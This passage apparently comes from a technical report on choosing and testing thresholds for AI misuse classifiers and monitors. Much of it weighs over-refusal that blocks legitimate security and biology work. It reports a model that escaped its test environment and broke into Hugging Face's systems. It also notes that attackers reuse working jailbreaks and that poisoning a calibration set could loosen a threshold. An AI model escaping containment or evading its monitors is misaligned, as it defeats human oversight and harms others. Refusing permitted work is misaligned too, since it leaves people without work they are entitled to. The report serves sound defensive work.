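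When reviewers are limited, reading the highest-scoring cases first is a sensible way to find the most violations, but it makes the miss rate depend on traffic and staffing. If the number of harmful requests rose tenfold, to 1,000 in a million, the threshold would have to rise to about 5.1 to keep the number of flags at 250. Almost every flag would be correct, so the system would seem to have improved if judged by precision alone, but the detection rate would fall from 73% to 25%, and 750 harmful requests would go unread.

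A provider can guard against this by declaring a maximum miss rate as well, and by adding reviewers or automatically blocking some cases when human review can no longer keep misses within that limit.

### Four thresholds for one detector

The table shows what each rule gives in the example. The last column is the number of false positives that would have to do as much harm as one miss for the threshold to result in the least total harm.

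| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate | Harmless requests flagged | Implied cost of one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses capped at 1% | 1.51 | 99% | about 66,000 | about 58,000 |
| Lowest expected cost, at 1,000 to one | 2.63 | 92% | about 4,300 | 1,000 |
| False positives capped at 0.1% | 3.09 | 84% | about 1,000 | about 170 |
| 250 flags for reviewers | 3.57 | 73% | about 177 | about 25 |

Choosing a cap implicitly sets how much a missed harmful request counts relative to a wrongful block. A provider that limits false positives to 0.1% here acts as if one missed weapons request mattered as much as about 170 wrongful blocks, even if nobody at the company has discussed that figure. If the provider calculates it, the people who approve the threshold can object to a specific number.

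Engineers can also combine the rules. The specimen declaration caps misses at 20% and false positives at 0.05%, and on this detector only a threshold of 3.29 meets both limits. With a better detector, a range of thresholds would meet both, and the provider could choose the cheapest. With a worse one, none would, and the provider would have to improve the detector or publicly loosen a limit.

### Anthropic's choice in 2025

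After the prototype, Sharma and colleagues built a second system, which covered chemical weapons, and set its thresholds by capping false positives. One classifier scored the user's input, and another scored the model's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway through. The two thresholds had to be chosen together because either classifier could block a conversation on its own. Two classifiers that each block 0.3% of harmless conversations can together block up to 0.6%.

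Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The whole system had to stay within three limits on harmless requests:

| Harmless requests | Limit |
|---|---|
| Conversations of several turns from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use | at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals than without the classifiers |
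| Single-turn requests from WildChat | false-positive rate of at most 5% |
| OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests that look harmful | at most 5 percentage points more refusals than without the classifiers |

The resulting system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

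The limit on added refusals was ten times as high on OR-Bench as on ordinary multi-turn conversations, so a person whose harmless work looks suspicious could face far more refusals than the average user. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions.

The researchers also applied their improved methods to the prototype's broader set of weapons rules. Refusals fell from about 44% of traffic to 1.74%, while fewer of the jailbreaks collected from the testers succeeded. The changes included new thresholds, more examples of harmless content and more varied training data. Most of the prototype's refusals were therefore unnecessary for its level of protection, although the testers had aimed their attacks at the prototype and might have found new weaknesses in its successor.

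### A permissive first stage and a strict second

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set a tighter limit on refusals for Anthropic's later classifiers. For their main comparisons, they chose thresholds at which a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They also reduced compute by using two stages. The first classifier used little compute and screened every exchange between user and model. The second was more accurate but used more compute, so it examined only the exchanges the first had flagged.

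The two stages need different thresholds because their errors have different consequences. If the first stage wrongly flags a harmless exchange, the second can still clear it, so the user notices nothing and the provider pays only for the extra check. If the first stage misses a harmful exchange, the second never sees it. Anthropic gives the same reason for tolerating more false positives at the first stage. To limit misses, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal testing. They set the second to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, which limits false positives.

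In the million-request example, a first stage that catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones passes 99 harmful and about 100,000 harmless requests to the second stage. If the second stage then blocks 85 of the 99 and 500 of the 100,000, the whole system has a detection rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. If the first stage caught only 85% of harmful requests, and the second still blocked the same share of the harmful requests it received, the whole system would catch 73%.

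Compute limits how much traffic the first stage can pass on to the second. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages use about 43% of the compute needed to run the second on everything. If the first stage passed on half of the traffic, the figure would be 83%.

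The final version replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the model's internal activity with almost no extra computation. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and for those exchanges the system combined the probe's score with the second classifier's. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would have blocked. It flagged 0.05% of requests, or about one in 110 of those that reached the second stage. A declaration for such a system should give the rates for both stages together, because the 5.5% measures workload and only the 0.05% would affect users.

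Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier system's 0.38%. A closer comparison in their table is with their own implementation of the earlier design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic with its threshold also set to 0.1% on WildChat. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the choice of threshold and other changes made before the two-stage design. The new design did do better against people trying to defeat it, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design.

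WildChat overestimated the refusal rate on Anthropic's traffic. Systems with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production requests. A service used mainly by chemists might instead have a higher refusal rate in production than on WildChat.

### Self-assessment and the review queue

Anthropic uses a different method to find misuse after the fact. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. A short added instruction prompts Claude to report whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

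On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority. The true detection rate may be lower than 78% because, as with OpenAI's automated image grader, violations that the stronger classifier overlooks do not count as misses. The true false-positive rate may also be lower than 1%, because a real violation that only self-assessment finds counts as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so some of its apparent false positives may be correct.

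凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article on the system, reports that detection at the same 1% false-positive rate ranged from about 16% for the smallest of four tested models to 96% for the largest. All four would have met a requirement that capped only false positives.

A false positive rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, too many for most review teams. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic does not use these flags to block answers. Instead, its system groups them by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to the safety team. This ranks cases to fit the reviewers' time and has them review accounts rather than single conversations.

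Grouping flags by account can filter out many random errors. If false flags were independent, a harmless account with 100 conversations would have a 0.3% chance of receiving five or more. An account with 20 harmful conversations would receive about 16 flags at a detection rate of 78%. But false flags are not independent for someone whose ordinary work looks dangerous. If the detector wrongly flags a fifth of a security researcher's conversations, 100 conversations will produce about 20 flags, more than the harmful account's 16. The reviewer then has to read the conversations to tell the two accounts apart.

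The same signal worked poorly for blocking. 凤凰网 reports that attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers who are refused immediately know to try again. A threshold that works for review may therefore be unsuitable for blocking, even with the same detector and the same requests.

### Who should set the costs

The company that sets the threshold bears only part of the harm from missed requests and wrongful blocks. The victims of a missed weapons request are mostly people who have never used the service. A wrongful block denies the user an answer, and it may also hurt people who would have benefited from the user's work, such as a patient or the owner of a hacked network. The company loses customers if it blocks too much and faces lawsuits and bad publicity if a miss becomes known. This may make it too cautious about harms that journalists can trace to its product, while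 the lost customers may matter more to it when nobody can trace the harm, as with a slightly more convincing fraud.

There is a good case for letting different people set the weights given to a miss and to a wrongful block. When a miss could kill many people, a public authority has the best claim to set its weight, as aviation authorities did for the failures in Pai's taxiing system. Deployers and users know more about the harm a wrongful block does. A hospital can explain what happens when a model refuses a question about a toxin, while an engineer at the provider can only guess. The deployer could reasonably set both weights for a rule against swearing, where a miss harms few people outside the service.

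One objection is that public bodies work too slowly for a detector whose threshold may need to change within hours. An authority could avoid this delay by setting error limits or a cost ratio and letting engineers choose the threshold. The engineers could adjust it without reopening the argument about whose losses count.

A single threshold for all users is also unnecessarily crude. Suppose a provider verifies the identity and work of some researchers, and only one in a million of their requests is harmful instead of one in 10,000. If a miss is still 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the best threshold for these researchers rises from 2.63 to 3.79, and the false-positive rate falls from 0.43% to less than 0.01%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because researchers' harmless requests tend to score higher than other people's. It would disappear if attackers could easily pass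 the verification.

### Blocked research and security work in 2026

Fable 5's wide safety margin, which Anthropic defended as a way to miss fewer harmful requests, led to a public dispute over these drawbacks. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports complaints from customers and researchers that the safeguards could intervene on the first message and that the service then quietly switched to a less capable model.

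Anthropic's stated rate of under 5% includes correct interventions. It is also a share of sessions, which makes it look worse when compared with the 0.05% of requests in Cunningham and colleagues' trial. If a session contained 20 requests with independent chances of being flagged, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. That is still five times the trial's rate, although the safeguards on Fable 5 covered more subjects.

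As Tech Jack Solutions points out, the figure is an average, and developers' uses of the model are not a random sample of sessions. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or security and the safeguards interrupted all of them, along with 1% of all others, the average would still be below 5%. The published rate could therefore mean a minor nuisance for everyone or a product that is useless to some professions.

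seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, tried to measure false positives by subject. It gave Fable 5 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test, and used Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. Almost everyone would agree that exam questions are harmless, so nearly every block is a false positive. However, the questions resemble a student's work more than a researcher's, and seconds0 warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

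Anthropic's August update sharply reduced how often biology questions went to a weaker model, which partly supports the researchers' complaint. If the miss rate stayed the same, most of the earlier interruptions had brought no safety benefit. If it rose, the company had decided that its June setting gave too little weight to researchers' time.

Security specialists object that blocks delay urgent work. Bianco (2026) makes this case in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of Cisco, which sells security products. His main example is an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Its staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model they could run themselves. Bianco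 argues that most organisations could not have made that switch, whereas attackers can choose a model with fewer restrictions.

This argument affects both costs. Wrongly blocking someone who is responding to a break-in does far more harm than wrongly blocking a student doing homework, so a provider that uses a single average for c_FP will block too many incident responders. The cost of a miss, c_FN, should count only the harm that the model adds beyond what the attacker could do with other tools. If a freely available model would have helped just as much, c_FN is lower and the threshold should be higher. Bianco believes that such models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. But a low threshold remains justified where the restricted model is still much better at attacking systems.

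One incident can show that a wrongful block is harmful, but not how often such blocks happen. Bianco recommends that security teams monitor how often their models refuse. The published average does not give the false-positive rate for security work, but these records could if someone outside the team confirms that the refused requests were legitimate.

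## Testing whether the threshold meets its limit

A provider that sets a threshold on a calibration set knows only how the detector performs on those cases. A threshold that flags 0.1% of the harmless requests in the set may flag 0.06% or 0.15% of the harmless requests that users send next month, even if both come from the same population. The provider therefore needs a separate test before it can say that the system meets its error limits.

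### Chance in the calibration set

In the million-request example, an engineer who capped false positives at 0.1% put the threshold just below the tenth-highest of 10,000 harmless scores. That score depends partly on chance. If the calibration set contains unusually few odd-looking requests, its top scores are lower than usual and the threshold is too low. With 10,000 randomly drawn requests, the true false-positive rate has a 46% chance of exceeding 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.157%.

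A threshold that only just meets the limit on a sample of data will have a true error rate above the limit about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases, half of them negative on average, and chose the lowest threshold in each that kept the false-positive rate on that dataset within 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate within 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, a common precaution that averages the error rate over five parts of the data, did not help.

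Some overshoots are too large to be chance. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score emails for phishing and spam, with a false-positive limit of 1%. When Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the scores, a threshold tuned on one set of emails gave a false-positive rate of 4.0% on another. The tuning set held 1,705 legitimate emails, so a threshold with a true rate of 4% should have flagged about 68 of them, but the limit allowed only 17. Claude returned only 11 different scores, so many emails were tied, and moving the threshold by one score could change the false-positive rate by several percentage points. Mishandled ties or some difference between the two sets of emails are more likely explanations than chance.

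### Choosing the cut-off on the test data

The error is worse if a developer uses the same cases both to choose the threshold and to report how well it works. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on real patients in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies of the questionnaire and treated them as a complete population. The best cut-off in that population was 8, which detected 80.4% of people with depression and correctly cleared 82.0% of the others, the highest sum of those two rates at any cut-off.

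Levis and colleagues then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes, found the best cut-off in each sample and calculated its accuracy on the same sample. For comparison, they applied the fixed cut-off of 8 to every sample.

| Participants per sample | Average error in the detection rate, cut-off chosen on the sample | Average error, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
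| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

With 100 participants, the "optimal" cut-off ranged from 2 to 21. Such a sample contains only about ten people with depression, so one person more or less above the cut-off changes the detection rate by ten points, and the search picks whichever cut-off looks best by chance. In samples of 100, the sum of the two rates at the chosen cut-off was on average 7 points higher than the true sum at a cut-off of 8. Lower cut-offs do detect more people, but this excess cannot be real because no cut-off has a higher true sum than 8 does.

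*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that a report on a medical diagnostic test should contain. Under one item, researchers should define and justify their cut-offs, "distinguishing pre-specified from exploratory". Researchers fix a pre-specified cut-off before they see the results, and derive an exploratory one from the data. They may publish either kind, but readers should expect an exploratory cut-off to do worse on new patients. Reports should also give the intended sample size and the precision of each estimate, such as a 95% confidence interval.

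Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) adapted the list to medical AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, after consulting more than 240 people. The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist keeps the rule on cut-offs. It also includes items for reporting the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and whether the data match the population the test is meant for.

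A checklist does not make researchers comply. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies reported only 1.4 more items on average after the first version appeared in 2003. One research group left the line for intended sample size blank in its completed copy of the AI checklist. Even so, the distinction would take AI companies little effort to adopt, because a dated declaration already shows that the threshold was pre-specified.

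### Set, freeze, test, report

The procedure that follows from this has four steps.

1. Set the threshold on the calibration set.
2. Freeze the threshold and everything that affects the score, including the model version, the prompt and any averaging of repeated scores.
3. Run the frozen system on test cases that nobody used for training or calibration, labelled according to the declared standard.
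4. Report the number of cases, the number of errors and an interval for each error rate.

If the system fails and the engineer adjusts the threshold, the next test needs fresh cases. Otherwise the test set turns into a second calibration set, and after enough attempts some threshold will pass by luck.

The usual interval for such counts is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose the detector wrongly flags x of n harmless cases. The upper end of a 95% interval is the true rate p at which x or fewer false positives would have a probability of only 2.5%:

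the sum, for i from 0 to x, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

The lower end is the rate at which x or more false positives would have a probability of 2.5%. The interval is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The usual "plus or minus" formula approximates that distribution with a bell curve and is unreliable when errors are rare. If the test finds no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would wrongly imply that the provider had proved the system never fails.

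When the question is whether a rate is below a limit, only the upper end matters, so the whole 5% goes there. With no false positives in n cases, the formula then reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For a limit of 0.1%:

n = log 0.05 ÷ log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a provider needs to test about 3,000 harmless cases and find no false positives. The number of cases needed is roughly three divided by the limit, so a limit of 0.05% takes about 6,000.

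Good detectors will often fail a test of that size. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the detector still has a 78% chance of at least one false positive in 2,995 cases. A larger test can allow a few errors, which makes such a detector more likely to pass.

| False positives allowed | Harmless cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
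|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,700 | 31% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 77% |

The specimen declaration would probably fail this test because its detector's false-positive rate of 0.05% and miss rate of 20% exactly equal its limits. When a system's true rate equals the limit, the provider has at most a 5% chance of showing that the rate is below the limit, however many cases it tests. Moving the threshold can't help, because no other setting meets both limits, so the provider would need a better detector or looser limits.

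### The shortage of harmful examples

Harmless requests are plentiful, so the work of building a test of 17,000 is mostly labelling. Harmful requests are rare. The 100 depression studies had a median of 194 participants and a median of 28 participants with depression. Tong and colleagues applied their methods to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where 60 of 6,365 observations preceded one. Small numbers of positive cases leave the miss rate very uncertain, as the exact intervals show for a detector that misses 20% of its test cases.

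| Harmful test cases | Misses | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.5% to 56% |
| 30 | 6 | 8% to 39% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 23% |

If a detector misses 15% of test cases, it takes roughly 200 cases to show that its miss rate is below 20%. Limits for single categories are harder to test. The specimen allows a miss rate of at most 10% for biological weapons, and showing that a detector meets this limit would take 29 such requests with no misses. If ten in every million requests are about pathogens, as in the earlier example, the service would have to find every such request among about three million to collect that many.

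A provider could not find every harmful request its detector misses, because the missed ones look like ordinary traffic. At setting B, nearly a million requests go unflagged, and 20 of them are harmful. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged requests at random would have an 18% chance of finding at least one. Providers instead write harmful examples themselves or collect them from testers, so they measure the miss rate on those examples rather than on what users send.

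The intervals also assume that the cases are independent. If 200 harmful prompts are rewordings of 20 ideas, a detector that recognises an idea will probably catch all ten versions of it, so the test gives the provider little more information than 20 prompts would. To calculate a valid interval, the provider has to count each idea as one case.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A separate test can reveal a bad threshold but cannot prevent one. Statisticians have devised rules for choosing a threshold that meets a limit with known reliability. These rules use only the order of the scores, so they work with any detector.

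The simplest rule comes from conformal prediction. The engineer sorts the n harmless calibration scores from lowest to highest, finds the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and flags only cases that score above it. Here α is the error limit, and the brackets mean rounding up. The rule assumes that the next harmless request is exchangeable with the calibration requests, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 requests is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it lands above the chosen position with a probability of at most α.

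With 10,000 requests and a limit of 0.1%, the position is 9,991, which is the tenth-highest score. This is nearly the same threshold the engineer found by counting. The formula matters more for small samples. With 500 requests, it gives position 501, which doesn't exist, so the system is not allowed to flag any requests. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 requests.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. It doesn't ensure that the threshold from any particular set meets the limit, and the 46% chance of exceeding the limit remains.

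Bista and colleagues applied the rule to their email detectors, using 2,000 legitimate emails they had set aside. Claude's false-positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, and its detection rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The formula itself explains little of this change, since it permits 19 flags on 2,000 emails where a simple count would permit 20. Using separate emails and treating ties strictly probably caused most of it.

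OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse under the same rule. It returned only ten different scores, and the next lower threshold would have given a false-positive rate of 1.5%, above the limit, so the detection rate dropped to 56.4%. Averaging three scores for each email produced a finer scale and raised the detection rate to 73.2% while keeping false positives within the limit. Bista and colleagues would reject a detector whose detection rate falls so much at the required limit.

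A provider that wants assurance about its own threshold, and not just about the average, can use the rule that Tong and colleagues propose for Neyman–Pearson classification. They choose the lowest position k in the sorted harmless scores for which

the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × (1 − α)ʲ × αⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ

The sum is the highest possible chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds α, and δ is the largest such chance the provider will accept. With 10,000 requests, α = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the position is 9,996, which is the fifth-highest score. The average false-positive rate then falls to about 0.05%, and at that rate the detector in the example catches about 80% of harmful requests instead of 84%.

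This rule assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the population and that nobody used them to train the detector. It needs at least log δ ÷ log(1 − α) cases, which is 2,995 for these values, the same number as the test with no errors needs. With only 999 cases, the conformal rule would allow a threshold at the highest score, but that threshold would have a 37% chance of breaking the limit. Looser limits need far fewer cases. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule with both α and δ at 10% by default, which requires only 22 cases.

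Some high-probability bounds are too loose for safety limits. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a procedure that guarantees a false-positive rate of at most the target plus a margin of √(log(2/δ) ÷ 2m), where m is the number of safe calibration cases. With 3,000 cases and δ = 5%, the margin is 2.5 percentage points, so a target of 0.1% guarantees only that the rate is at most 2.6%. Reducing the margin to 0.05 points would take more than seven million cases. The bound is loose because it covers every possible threshold, while the binomial rule covers only one.

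Some errors are matters of degree. A filter may catch three of the four dangerous passages in a document, for example. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the conformal rule to such losses. For a limit on missed passages, the engineer picks the highest threshold at which

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × average loss on the calibration set + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest loss that one case can cause. The cases must be exchangeable, and the loss in each case must never increase as the threshold falls. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the rule becomes (misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α. With 100 harmful examples and a limit of 20%, it permits 19 misses.

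Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the average share of each growth that the software missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results roughly followed a bell curve, about 45% of the divisions exceeded 10%. The guarantee allows this because it again applies only to the average across divisions.

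The method does not cover limits on precision. Raising the threshold usually reduces the share of flags that are wrong, but that share can rise again when few flags are left. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the error can then exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) covers such cases by adding an allowance for how much the result changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set. The guarantee is weaker if one case can shift the threshold a lot.

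### Systems that test repeatedly

The rules above assume one decision per case. A system that checks every message in a conversation, or every second of a journey, has many chances to raise a false alarm. Capuccini and Pai (2026), who both work for the scooter company Voi, solve this problem for rented scooters in *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control*. This Pai is not the one who analysed taxiing aircraft.

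Their detector reads the scooter's motion sensors and throttle, and each second it scores the last ten seconds of riding for signs of drunkenness. It combines the scores into a running average, which starts near the typical sober score so that a few odd seconds at the start don't trigger an alarm. The threshold comes from sober rides:

1. Train the scoring model on separate rides and freeze it.
2. Run the detector on each of K sober calibration rides with the alarm switched off, and record the highest value that the running average reaches.
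3. Sort these K peaks and set the threshold at the peak in position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
4. On a new ride, raise the alarm the first time the running average exceeds the threshold.

The running average crosses the threshold during a ride only if its peak is above the threshold. Each ride therefore needs only one comparison, between its peak and the threshold, and the conformal proof applies to the whole ride if the new sober ride is exchangeable with the calibration rides. With 43 calibration rides, the lowest possible limit is 1 ÷ 44, or 2.3%, with the threshold set at the highest peak among those rides.

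At that limit, the detector raised a false alarm on one of 45 sober rides. By the exact formula, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.8%, so the case for 2.3% depends on the proof and its assumptions rather than on the test. A version that judged each ten-second window separately raised false alarms on 11% of sober rides at the same limit, and on 80% at a limit of 20%. That version also used an uncalibrated threshold, so its false alarms can't be attributed to repeated testing alone.

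The detector caught 91% of the 46 rides at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% (95% interval 82% to 98%) and 50% of the rides at 0.05%. Every participant rode sober first and drunk afterwards, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the difference it detected.

A chat service could use the same algorithm by recording the highest score in each harmless conversation. A limit of 1% would then apply to whole conversations instead of single messages. The limit would hold on average over conversations of all lengths, but people who have long conversations would face more false alarms than people who ask one question, unless the provider set separate thresholds for them.

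### Other populations and people who adapt

All of these methods assume that future cases resemble the sample. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT, a smaller language model, on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on legitimate emails from another, its false-positive rate was 2.1%, above the 1% limit.

They also show that when the population changes, the false-positive rate is at most α + ε, where ε is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. This bound is of little use when the limit is strict. With α at 0.1%, an ε of 1% raises the bound to 1.1%, eleven times the limit. A calibration set also contains no information about how far next year's users will differ from this year's, so the provider has to keep checking after release.

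People who want a forbidden answer don't send a random selection of harmful requests. Once a wording works, they reuse it or pass it on. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 200 test prompts. The provider can report a miss rate of 15% for similar prompts, but the miss rate for a wording that attackers already know to work is 100%. Testing 2,000 similar prompts would narrow the confidence interval around that estimate but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to the attackers' success rate.

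Bista and colleagues exclude attacks from their guarantee. Disguising a harmful message lowers the detection rate, which the guarantee doesn't cover, but leaves the false-positive rate unchanged. Tampering with the calibration set can do more damage. With 10,000 cases and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so an attacker who added ten high-scoring harmful messages labeled harmless could raise the threshold enough to let similar messages through.

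Providers can hire people to attack the system, but the result measures effort rather than an error rate. Testers of Anthropic's later classifiers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. That count depends on the testers' skill, time and knowledge of the system, so the report should include these details alongside it. Dividing one by 198,000 would give a misleadingly low miss rate, because anyone who learned of the weakness before Anthropic fixed it could have used it repeatedly.

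## Keeping the operating point when models and traffic change

A system that passes its test can exceed its error limits a month later, even if nobody has changed the threshold. A new version of the model may score the same request differently, or users may start sending requests unlike those in the test. Either change can alter both error rates.

### A shift that leaves the AUC unchanged

Suppose an update adds 3 to every score a detector gives, and the threshold stays at 8.

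| Request | Kind | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 9 (flagged) | 12 (flagged) |
| B | harmful | 8 (flagged) | 11 (flagged) |
| C | harmless | 7 | 10 (flagged) |
| D | harmless | 6 | 9 (flagged) |
| E | harmful | 5 | 8 (flagged) |
| F | harmless | 4 | 7 |
| G | harmless | 3 | 6 |
| H | harmless | 2 | 5 |

Before the update, the detector flags two of the three harmful requests and none of the five harmless ones. Afterwards it flags all three harmful requests and two of the harmless ones, so the false-positive rate rises from zero to 40%. The AUC is 0.87 both times because the requests' ranking by score has not changed. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, the harmful one scores higher.

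Much smaller shifts matter when the limits are strict. In the million-request example, setting B has a threshold of 3.29, at which the service catches 80% of harmful requests and blocks about 500 harmless ones. An update that shifted every score by 0.5 in either direction would break the specimen declaration. If the scores rose, the service would catch 90% of harmful requests but block about 2,600 harmless ones. If they fell, it would block only about 75 harmless requests but catch only 66% of harmful ones.

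### Sixteen updates with a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim measured this effect on real models. They tested probes, which score a model's internal activity and are therefore sensitive to any change in the model. For each update, they trained probes on the old version and set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They used the same probes and threshold on the new version.

Shire and Kim tested 16 updates to publicly available models. They tested two of the updates on a second collection of prompts as well, for a total of 18 test cells. In each cell, they averaged the results over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts between setting the threshold and testing it. They classed a cell as stricter if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and as laxer if the rate fell to half or less.

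| Result at a 1% target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 8 cells | 2 cells |
| Laxer | none | 1 cell |
| Neither | 1 cell | 6 cells |

The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. The detection rate also rose, from 40% to 79%, so an engineer who looked only at detection would have thought the filter had improved. The AUC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any cell.

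The laxer cell is more worrying for safety. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's false-positive rate fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier value, and its detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. Users would have had fewer wrongful blocks to complain about, even though the probe caught half as many harmful prompts.

Shire and Kim warn against concluding from the table that turning a base model into an assistant disrupts a threshold more than later updates do, because the two phases differed in other ways. Most phase 1 updates turned a base model into an assistant, but the phase 1 models also received prompts as plain text, whereas nearly all the phase 2 models received them in their usual chat format. The researchers chose the phase 2 updates by a rule written in advance and had no such rule for phase 1. The phase 2 counts also depend on how the probe reads the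 prompt. In a variant that read only the last position in the formatted prompt, no phase 2 cell became stricter and more became laxer. The conclusion may still be right, since Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of other models in which updates to base models moved the threshold more.

A small amount of extra training can also change the error rate. Shire and Kim trained Mistral-7B for 25 steps on examples of safe behaviour, and the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer of the model reached 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions gave 1.6 times the target. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a provider should not assume that a safety update will leave its filters' error rates unchanged.

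All the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and none of the probes came from a company's product. A provider therefore can't use the study to predict how far its own threshold will move. But the study shows that the movement can be large, can go in either direction and can leave the AUC almost unchanged.

### Checking an update

Comparing the AUC before and after the update missed nearly all of the damage. Shire and Kim based their check on another researcher's criteria, under which an update fails if the AUC drops by at least 0.05 or falls below 0.70. None of the 18 cells failed under these criteria.

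Their alternative re-estimates the false-positive rate from the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold. The provider scores these stored prompts with the old and new models and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each set of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the false-positive rate has changed by a factor of:

[1 − Φ((T − m₁) ÷ s₁)] ÷ [1 − Φ((T − m₀) ÷ s₀)]

Here T is the threshold, m₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, m₁ and s₁ are the values after it, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The check raises an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. At setting B, harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an update changed these to 0.3 and 1.1, the estimated false-positive rate would be 6.5 times as high. The change in the mean alone would make it only 2.8 times as high, so a provider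 that tracked only the average score would underestimate the increase.

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of a phase 1 update and a model layer. They called a combination damaged if the false-positive rate on separate test prompts had at least doubled or halved.

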